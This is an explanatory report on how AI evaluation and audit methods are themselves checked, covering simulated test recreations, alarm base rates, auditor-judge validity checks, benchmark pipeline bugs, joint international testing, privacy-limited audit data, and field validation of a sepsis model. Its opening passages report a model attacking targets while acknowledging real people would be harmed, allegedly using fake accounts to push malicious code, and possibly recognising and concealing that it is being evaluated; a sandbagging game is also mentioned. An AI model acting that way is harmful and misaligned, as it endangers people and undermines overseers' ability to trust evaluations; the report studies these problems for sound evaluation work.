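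Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

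XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A trial on small model organisms cannot settle such a dispute, since those models may not recognise tests at all. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

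### Comparing predictions with real use

A company could test an assessment method by using it to predict how often a model will misbehave after release, then counting how often it does. The company would have to record the prediction before release, examine a random sample of real conversations, and judge them by the same standard the assessment used. Companies have published very few tests of this kind.

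There is more work on making tests resemble real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real, public coding session and has the model continue it. According to the paper, Anthropic started audits of Mythos 5 from selected sessions in which its own staff used Claude Code, a programming tool. Starting from a real session avoids many of the inconsistencies that let a model recognize an invented scenario. But selected sessions cannot show how common a fault is, and a realistic test can still make a wrong prediction.

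AISI's recreation of its hacking incident is a useful partial check. The simulation produced the same kind of reasoning as the original event, which is evidence that simulations can reproduce behaviour seen on the open internet. However, the investigators already knew what they were trying to reproduce, and the original event was also a test.

Outsiders cannot yet repeat a full comparison because they would need the company's conversation logs, the exact model and settings behind the prediction, and permission to publish. Public coding sessions can replace some of the logs, but people who publish their sessions may not be typical users.

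Even a company with all the data could find the results hard to interpret. If a test predicts a fault in one conversation in 100 and the company finds it in one in 10,000, the method may have been wrong, or the company may have fixed the fault before release. The comparison is easiest to interpret when the company did not try to fix the fault, or when it reruns the test on the released version.

### When flaws are rare

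Even if a method's error rates carry over to proprietary models, its alarms may be much less trustworthy than they were in a trial, where flawed models may be far more common. If a share b of models is flawed, and a method has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the share of its alarms that are right is

sb ÷ [sb + f(1 − b)].

The table applies this to 1,000 models, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

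| | Half the models are flawed | 2% of the models are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that the method flags | 400 of 500 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound models that it flags | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 89% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged models that are flawed | 18% | 0.5% |

A clean result looks more reassuring in the second column, but mainly because few models were flawed to begin with.

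A drop in sensitivity would make the alarms even less reliable. Szablewski and colleagues found a 2.5-fold difference between two ways of planting a quirk. If sensitivity fell by that factor, it would be 32%, and only 6% of the alarms would be right when 2% of models are flawed.

The method would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% for 89% of its alarms to be correct at that base rate and with the original sensitivity. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, evaluators would have to test about 1,500 sound models without a false alarm, but the final sandbagging game had only three sound models.

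A company could instead check every flagged model with a second method. If that method had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first method's, 57% of the models flagged by both would be flawed. The share would be lower if the same harmless oddities triggered false alarms in both methods.

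## Checking a method when no correct answers exist

Researchers can score a method against flaws they have planted, but an organisation choosing between AI models usually has no known answers to check against. A Norwegian public agency, for example, might want to know which of two language models would give citizens safer advice in Norwegian. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *When No Benchmark Exists* that the main collection of Norwegian language tests has no safety section, and that multilingual safety benchmarks leave out Norwegian.

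One proposal is to check the method the way a cook might check kitchen scales without knowing the true weight of anything. The reading should rise when the cook adds flour, not depend much on who reads the dial, and be about the same when the same flour is weighed again.

Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses two language models to assess a third. The auditor plays a user and holds a conversation with the model under test, starting from a written scenario. The judge reads the conversation and gives it a grade from 0, for the most severe failure, to 4. If there are N scenarios with grades s₁ to s_N, then

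score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ 4N.

The highest possible score is 100. A high average can hide a serious failure. On the eight scenarios used to validate the tool, a model with seven top grades and one 0 would score 87.5. SimpleAudit therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0.

### Does the score respond to a known difference?

Nobody knows exactly how safe any of these models is, but researchers can make one less safe on purpose. Gautam and colleagues compared three open-weight models with "abliterated" copies, whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. They tested every model and copy ten times. If the score reflects safety at all, the copies should do worse.

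They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered copy. A score no better than chance would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. With the two larger auditors and judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Ten runs of each model make 100 pairs, so the lowest figure means about 89 pairs were in the right order. But that figure's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.71 to 1.00.

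This is a fairly easy test. The altered copies refuse very little and score near the bottom of the scale, whereas an agency would be choosing between two ordinary models that both refuse most harmful requests. A method that passes the test may still be unable to detect the smaller difference between two such models.

### How much depends on the auditor and the judge

The score could also separate the models for the wrong reasons, for instance because one judge is harsher than another. Gautam and colleagues varied all three roles, using auditors and judges with 4 to 122 billion parameters, and calculated how much of the variation in scores each role explained. Their statistic, partial eta-squared, is the share of the variation that a role explains after the variation due to the other two roles is excluded. The three values need not add up to 1, but the last row of the table converts them into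 relative amounts of variation.

| Role | Ordinary models and altered copies | Ordinary models only |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Variation due to auditor and judge together, relative to the model | 67% | 82% |

The model under test has the largest influence on scores in both columns, as the check requires. But when only ordinary models are compared, as a buyer would do, the auditor and judge together matter almost as much. Two agencies that tested the same model with different auditors and judges could not compare their scores.

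Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's influence disappears if an agency looks only at the difference between two models' scores, because a harsh judge lowers both, but they did not measure how much. The auditor's influence does not cancel out, because a more capable auditor pushes harder and exposes more failures in ordinary models, while the altered copies' scores are already low and can drop little further. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the ordinary models' scores vanished. An auditor that is very good at provoking failures can therefore be a poor choice for comparing models.

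A more basic problem is that small judges miss many of the failures that GPT-5 rates as severe. Gautam and colleagues had judges of different sizes grade the same conversations as GPT-5. The smallest gave a passing or low-severity grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had put in the two most serious categories. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it graded the conversations again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people, so they don't count any failure that both GPT-5 and the judge overlook.

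### Does the score settle on repetition?

For ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle to within about a point by ten runs.

That conclusion is too generous, because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average, and 8.3 ÷ 9 is 0.92. Any tool, however erratic, would show the same ninefold drop. A more useful measure is how far the average of ten new runs would be from the long-run average. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it would be nearly 3 points. These figures are for individual scenarios, and a score averaged over a whole set of scenarios would be steadier.

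Ten runs may still be enough for some decisions. In a worked example, Gautam and colleagues compared two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Among the versions with 27 billion parameters, Borealis averaged 43.7 and Gemma 3 averaged 37.6. Based on the variation between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 11 points, which puts Borealis ahead on these scenarios with this auditor and judge. The smallest versions differed by only 0.8 points, well within the variation between runs.

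The choice of measure can also change how models rank. On the scenarios about the Norwegian language, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis had a slightly higher average than Gemma, but its critical rate was 3.8 percentage points worse. An agency that cared mostly about the worst failures would rank Gemma higher.

### The same checks applied to Petri

Gautam and colleagues then ran the checks on Petri, the open-source auditing agent whose summaries distracted the auditor in AuditBench. Petri grades conversations on 38 scales. Its developers built it to find unexpected behaviour quickly and caution that its scores are more informative for comparing models than as absolute figures.

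One scale, "concerning", passed all three checks. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for every combination of model, auditor and judge in the trial, and its scores depended more on the model under test than on the auditor or the judge. Luck is not a plausible explanation, even though Gautam and colleagues needed only one of 38 scales to pass. If a scale had nothing to do with safety, it would perfectly separate ten runs of each model by chance only about once in 185,000 tries.

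Other scales failed. Scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended heavily on the model and hardly at all on the auditor or judge, but the scale's AUROC was 0.39 for the medium-sized model and 0.54 for the largest, no better than guessing. Its scores varied with model size because smaller models behaved more oddly. The "admirable" scale did not show that the model mattered more than the judge (partial eta-squared was 0.20 for the model and 0.26 for the judge). Another 21 scales registered little or nothing in these scenarios.

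These failures are good evidence that the checks are at least somewhat rigorous. A buyer would learn very little from checks that every scale passed.

### A bad tool that would pass

Passing Gautam and colleagues' checks shows that the tool responds to the model's behaviour rather than to noise. They say explicitly that it does not show that a score reflects real-world safety. People who know the field still have to decide whether the scenarios cover the right dangers.

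A tool could pass these checks without measuring safety well. Suppose it only counted refusals. It would separate ordinary models from their altered copies, because the copies no longer refuse. Its results would depend mainly on the model and would probably be stable. The tool would pass, but it would give its highest score to a model that refused every request. Testing it on a second contrast, such as a model trained to give confident but false medical advice, would reveal the flaw.

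Every model tested in the checks, and every auditor and judge behind the main results, also came from a single family, Qwen3.5. Earlier research has found that language models tend to favour their own output when they grade, and this design could not detect whether a judge favoured models from its own family. In a separate comparison with a Qwen3.5 judge, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 68 on three sets of English scenarios, while a Gemma model with 27 billion averaged 22. The Qwen model may have behaved better, or the judge may have favoured it. Finding out would require grading the same conversations with a judge from a third family or with human graders.

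Gautam and colleagues suggest testing their checks in two further ways, by comparing the scores with human judgement and by seeing whether the checks reject tools deliberately made useless.

### When the check produces its own result

A validity check is also software, and errors in it can look like findings. Li and colleagues audited their own work and found unreadable answers and edits that never reached the scored text. They give several more examples.

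To check a benchmark, they measured how much its score changed after edits that altered the meaning of its questions, and divided this by the change after edits that altered only the format or wording. They set a minimum divisor of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A high ratio suggests that the score depends on the questions' meaning. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the ratios for their two models were 13.0 and 8.3.

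While repairing an earlier fault, Li and colleagues introduced a new one into the scoring of ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising hateful text. The software looked for the model's answer among its 50 most likely next tokens. Often neither possible answer was among them, so the software recorded the same default answer each time. Harmless edits therefore appeared to change nothing. Edits to the meaning appeared to change the score by 0.2, but only because the answer key had changed while the recorded answer had not. The ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or 20, which is better than either of the genuine TruthfulQA results. They noticed the fault only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

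In another case, the software scored CrowS-Pairs backwards. The test presents two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the software marked the more stereotyped one as correct. One model chose the stereotype almost every time, so its accuracy of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness.

Some results would be ambiguous even if the software had no faults. BBQ tests whether a model's answers change when the question mentions a different social group. One model's score didn't change at all, which could mean it was perfectly fair, or it may have been guessing, since it was right only 34% of the time with three options to choose from.

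Li and colleagues propose a six-point checklist for such checks. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could reach its highest grade, because the team had not yet fully implemented three of the six points. More practically, they suggest that auditors publish a log of every error they find, including the wrong number and whether a repair caused it.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applies a similar approach to cybersecurity, checking each of eight benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure. It records whether a failure is present separately from how much the failure changes the scores, because measuring the change sometimes requires settings that nobody can reconstruct.

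### How often benchmark designers look for evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how the designers of language-model benchmarks support their claim that the tests measure what they are supposed to. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a standard set of questions about each paper.

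About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, since researchers don't agree on what "harmlessness" means. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks. About 35% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, the usual way to look for convergent evidence.

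Bean and colleagues report how reliable their review was. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the review found that only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and it would take a great deal of reviewer error for the true share to be a majority. The review covers only papers published up to 2024 and excludes the private tests that companies run on their own models.

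### The same test in several laboratories

Several laboratories can also run the same test and see whether they agree. Government AI institutes have done this since 2024 through an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union.

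The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, in which three institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1 405B. They used the same public benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test in which some questions have no answer). Each team made and recorded its own detailed testing choices.

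| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Both benchmarks have answer keys, so these disagreements were entirely about method. For GSM8K, the teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how much room the model had to write out its reasoning. After they dealt with these, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points from 89.9%, a figure that a team working alone would have had little reason to doubt.

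The SQuAD2.0 gap came from deliberate choices. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time improving the prompt, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, over 20 times either team's stated error. These errors account for chance in the sample of questions, but not for how a laboratory sets up the test. The chemical risk analysts' error ranges were also narrower than the differences between teams.

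Neither SQuAD2.0 score is necessarily wrong. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for outside evaluators, says that laboratories should always grade answers the same way, but that whether they should use the same prompts depends on what they want to measure. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should tune the prompt to that model, while one who wants to know how it performs for typical users should keep the prompt close to ordinary use.

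*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports a second exercise, on testing in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, on AI agents, without naming the models. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one through the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with the same simulated tools. Institutes from the other countries helped grade the results, so this part compared graders more than laboratories.

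Two language models also acted as judges. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the human graders about whether the agent had passed in 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. These disagreement rates support NAAIMES's advice to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

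The human grades are an imperfect standard too. Graders sometimes disagreed about the same record, for example over whether sending a patient's details to a doctor counts as a leak. In a follow-up study, SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, suggest that some inconsistencies reflect differing opinions about a task and its context. Clearer instructions would make the graders agree more often, but that agreement wouldn't prove their grades were correct.

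The exercise also raised doubts about what the pass rate measures. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results, suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools failed more often there. They expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

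For the other part of the exercise, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models hacking challenges from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The three agreed on the tools, the limit on text, the number of attempts and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then varied these settings and the prompt one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most, while changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. In the detailed results, a higher temperature hurt Model E's performance and had little effect on Model F, but the summary of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.

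Even with identical settings, a single attempt did not reliably show whether a model could solve a challenge. On 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two laboratories that tried each challenge once could therefore disagree about many of them even if they used the same method. The results on fraud and leaks come from a single run for each model and language.

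## Records from deployed systems

In a joint test, the laboratories choose the tasks, whereas records from a deployed system cover what people used it for and sometimes what happened next. The records can therefore show whether an earlier assessment was right. If a vendor rated a tool as accurate based on its own tests, a customer can use the records to count how often the tool was wrong. But the company that runs the system usually holds the records and decides what to release and in what form.

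### Forms of sharing

Raw records, with a row for each person or conversation, let an auditor ask questions that nobody planned for, but they expose users' private data. Aggregates expose much less. For each group of applicants, a lender might release a confusion matrix, which is a table that counts right and wrong approvals and refusals. An auditor can calculate error rates from these tables but cannot find out why two groups' rates differ.

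A company can also add random noise, and differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much is enough. It requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so readers learn almost nothing about any individual. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees very little privacy.

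Noise in individual records need not ruin the totals. Suppose software stores each person's true yes-or-no answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. If the true share of yes answers is t, the stored share will be about q = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t). An auditor who knows p can therefore recover the true share:

t = (q − 1 + p) ÷ (2p − 1).

With p = 75%, a stored share of 40% implies a true share of 30%, although nobody can be sure of any one person's answer. This estimate is less precise than one made from the true answers, and in this example the auditor would need between four and five times as many records to match that precision.

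Synthetic records are rows that software generates to reproduce the statistical patterns in the real ones. With remote queries, the data stay on the company's servers, and the auditor sends a question and gets back only the answer.

### How the form changes the findings

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested how well auditors can measure unfairness from several of these forms. The Oxford researchers used two public American datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and the other covering 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend within three years and another to predict who had public health insurance. They then acted as auditors, using the 30% of records held out of training.

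For the parole model, the researchers measured the demographic parity gap, here the difference between the shares of Black and white people that the model labels as future reoffenders. For the insurance model, they averaged the differences between the groups in false-positive and true-positive rates. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also made versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

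An audit of the full records gave the reference estimate and its 95% confidence interval. The table shows how often audits of poorer data gave an estimate inside that interval.

| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrices with noise (ε = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A random 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
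| Records without the weakest predictor | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| Synthetic records from CTGAN | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records from PrivBayes | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

This is a strict measure, because an audit can miss the interval slightly and still reach the right conclusion. Audits on the synthetic records missed it by much more. PrivBayes, a generator with built-in differential privacy, made every model look fair, including those with large gaps. CTGAN and two other generators preserved some of the difference between fair and unfair models but always understated the gap.

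Noisy counts did well because the noise was small compared with the counts. At ε = 0.5, the method that Zaccour and colleagues used changes each count by about two people on average, which hardly matters when the count is in the hundreds. At ε = 0.05 it changes each count by about 20, and results from small samples became unreliable. Counts can also be enough for a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only confusion matrices, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

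Small samples could reverse a finding. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, 25% of samples of 500 records and more than 10% of samples of 1,000 suggested that the model disadvantaged the wrong group.

Missing predictors are a problem only when the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records. If the company supplies the decisions its system made, removing other columns doesn't change the measured gap. An auditor who has to run the model may not know that predictors are missing, because companies often keep the full list secret.

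The plain-language summary *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) advises taking a worrying finding seriously even when the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. The researchers' results support this reasoning for synthetic records and missing predictors. But when a model was fair and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group, the audit exaggerated the disparity. A company could reasonably ask an auditor to rule out this error.

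The experiment covers two datasets and models that give yes-or-no answers. It provides little evidence about audits of chatbot conversations, where removing private details and deciding what counts as a failure are much harder.

### Synthetic records made for one question

Synthetic records can do better if the company knows what the auditor intends to measure. Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, propose an audit in which the auditor never queries the model:

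1. The auditor tells the company how many records they want and which group they are concerned about.
2. The company runs its model on some of its own internal data.
3. It chooses a way to protect the results, either by adding noise to the records or by training a generator on them.
4. It uses this to produce the audit dataset.
5. It sends the dataset to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the fairness gap.

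The scheme addresses the problem that outsiders running a black-box audit don't know what population the system serves. Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned over $50,000, then audited it with data on people from other states. The model was almost perfectly fair, with a true gap between men and women of 0.01. The audits were off by 0.13 on average, and data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion.

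In trials on two public datasets, P2NIA estimated the gap much more accurately than a black-box audit did, but the setup favored P2NIA in two ways. First, the black-box auditor drew every attribute at random from its possible values, as if every age and occupation were equally common. A real auditor would at least use census data. Second, the main results used weak privacy protection (ε = 10). By the paper's formula, noise at that level leaves a yes-or-no entry unchanged 99.995% of the time, so the noisy records were almost identical to the real ones. The estimates became less accurate with stronger privacy.

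P2NIA's synthetic records probably succeeded where those in the Oxford experiment failed because Bourrée and colleagues told their generators to preserve the relationships between group, true outcome and prediction. An auditor who later wanted to compare different groups would have no assurance that the records preserved these relationships for those groups. To answer the original question, the company could have sent noisy counts instead of synthetic records.

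The scheme also relies on the company's honesty. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that P2NIA does not prove that the predictions in the dataset came from the model, so a company could change them. The theorems on manipulated audits suggest that it would not need to change many.

### Sending the question to the data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, built PySyft, a system for remote queries. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that the company being audited puts its data on a server and gives the auditor a fake dataset with the same structure. The auditor writes and tests a program on the fake data, then submits it. If the company approves the program, it runs on the real data and the auditor receives the result.

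The design can also bring in data that the company lacks. OpenMined gives the example of a streaming service that has a record of which film it recommended but not of whether the viewer slept badly afterwards. An auditor could combine records from several organisations inside a secure enclave, a chip that lets each of them check what software it is running. This would help establish ground truth, since many harms happen after a user has left the product.

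EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, piloted the system with OpenMined on a private set of over 200,000 training documents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the set contained information about dangerous pathogens, and searched for three relatively harmless biological agents as substitutes. The UK's AI institute had supplied some of the documents that mentioned these agents. EleutherAI could score the search because it knew which documents were relevant.

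| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of retrieved documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |

The pilot showed that an outsider can run a custom test on private data without seeing it. However, the test was a weak keyword search that missed 43% of the documents about influenza, and in a real audit the evaluator would not have known this. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure a method's performance on their own data before running it remotely.

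Remote queries leave the company with considerable control. It can refuse a question, and in the pilot EleutherAI inspected the results before it released a summary. EleutherAI acknowledges that the evaluator needs a way to verify that the program ran as written and on the promised data. Otherwise, the evaluator has to trust the answer as they would a spreadsheet.

### The missing half of Facebook's users

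Facebook supplied the best-documented case of a company unintentionally giving researchers bad data. Through the research consortium Social Science One, it released a dataset of web links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, with the numbers of views, clicks and reactions for each. Researchers could break these numbers down by users' age, country and political leaning. They queried the dataset through Facebook's servers, and Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* describes the data there as differentially private.

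In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures in data it had shared with academics left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its US users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported in the *New York Times* that academics had by then spent two years using the data to study misinformation. Facebook told them that the figures for other countries appeared to be accurate.

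According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto, an Italian social media researcher, was the first to catch the error, by comparing the dataset with Facebook's public report on its most widely viewed content. Checks within the dataset would have been much less likely to expose the problem, because figures for half the users can be consistent with one another. Having a second team repeat an analysis would not have helped either, since that team would have had the same incomplete data.

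Another group had already seen a sign of the error without recognising it. In July 2021 it published an estimate, based on Facebook's dataset, that fake news made up 10% of clicks on links. For the same links, the group found a figure of 7% in browsing records from an independent panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement firm. But the sources differed in other ways, such as how they covered phones and desktop computers, and any of these could have explained the gap.

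Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reported in *Addendum to: Research note* that with the corrected data, the group's estimate fell to 7%, exactly matching the panel. If the missing users accounted for half of all clicks, only about 4% of their clicks can have gone to fake news. The error therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that it was an accident.

The group's main conclusion still held. Among all links in the panel, including rarely shared ones, fake news accounted for 2.5% of clicks. The 100-share threshold, which Facebook had disclosed, had therefore inflated the figure nearly threefold. This was a larger distortion than Facebook caused by mistakenly leaving out half of the population.

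A recipient could have asked Facebook how many people were in each political category, including those with no known leaning, and compared the sum with its published number of American users. A mismatch between these totals would have had fewer innocent explanations. Differential privacy would not have prevented this check, because noise that hides one person barely affects a count of millions. Differential privacy also does nothing to ensure that the data are complete.

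Researchers still use the dataset. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) uses a version of it to study how Facebook amplified 130,448 widely shared links.

### OpenAI's training-loss record

OpenAI's release of November 2026 was tiny by comparison. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn by predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text the model has not seen, take the probability p that it gave to the correct token. With N tokens,

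loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of 0.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Put another way, the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and then rose by 17% a year. (The typical probability here is the geometric mean, which equals e^−loss.)

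Users of Facebook's dataset, which had trillions of cells, needed an outside source to discover what was wrong with it. OpenAI's record was small enough for critics to examine point by point within days. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of their doubts. OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

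OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 50. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token will be 0.5 and 0.625. A change to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look sharper.

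Others accept the figures but dispute what they mean. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the accumulated improvements then arrived all at once in spring 2026. If so, METR's calculation describes the past correctly but is a poor guide to the future.

The record also allowed outsiders to test loss as an assessment method. Pachocki proposes that companies use it to set shared safety limits. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Their loss was roughly the same, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated them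 as equals.

Anthropic published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Kaplan also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the losses, because that would require both the models and the private code. Anthropic's curve could serve as a check on them only if the two companies measured the same text in the same way. METR could verify the slope of OpenAI's line but not the points on it.

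### Evidence gathered without the company

Users can supply records directly. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, ran a panel of Facebook users who let its software collect what appeared in their news feeds. *How We Investigated Facebook’s Most Popular Content* (2021) first ranked websites by how many different panelists saw a link to each, the measure Facebook uses in its public report. The panel's top 20 was similar to Facebook's, which is good evidence that the panel could represent Facebook's 220 million American users for this purpose.

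The Markup then counted how many times links to each site appeared, so a site that one person saw 50 times counted 50 times instead of once. Many sensationalist news and opinion sites now ranked above mainstream ones. Facebook's figures had been correct, but its choice of measure made these sites look less prominent. Panels of this kind are vulnerable to pressure from the company. Zaccour and colleagues cite the group AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram, which ended for this reason.

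Customers may have better records than panels do, because they often learn how things turned out. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, supplies hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine compared the model's warnings with what happened in nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because an accurate warning can still come too late to be useful.

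The result was an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The study checked Epic's assessment method as well as its model. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The main disagreement was over the ground truth each side used to measure the model. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, and the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins.

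Later studies showed that a test at one hospital is not enough to establish the model's accuracy either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of several centres in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. TechTarget reports a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, in which the sepsis model averaged 0.65.

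Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own data and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, which addresses two of the criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, a large share of which were false. The study recommends that every hospital validate the model locally.

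Customers of AI companies could run similar checks. A software firm, for example, knows which of a model's changes to its code later failed. But few customers are as well equipped to run them as a large teaching hospital, which has its own statisticians and records a diagnosis for every patient.

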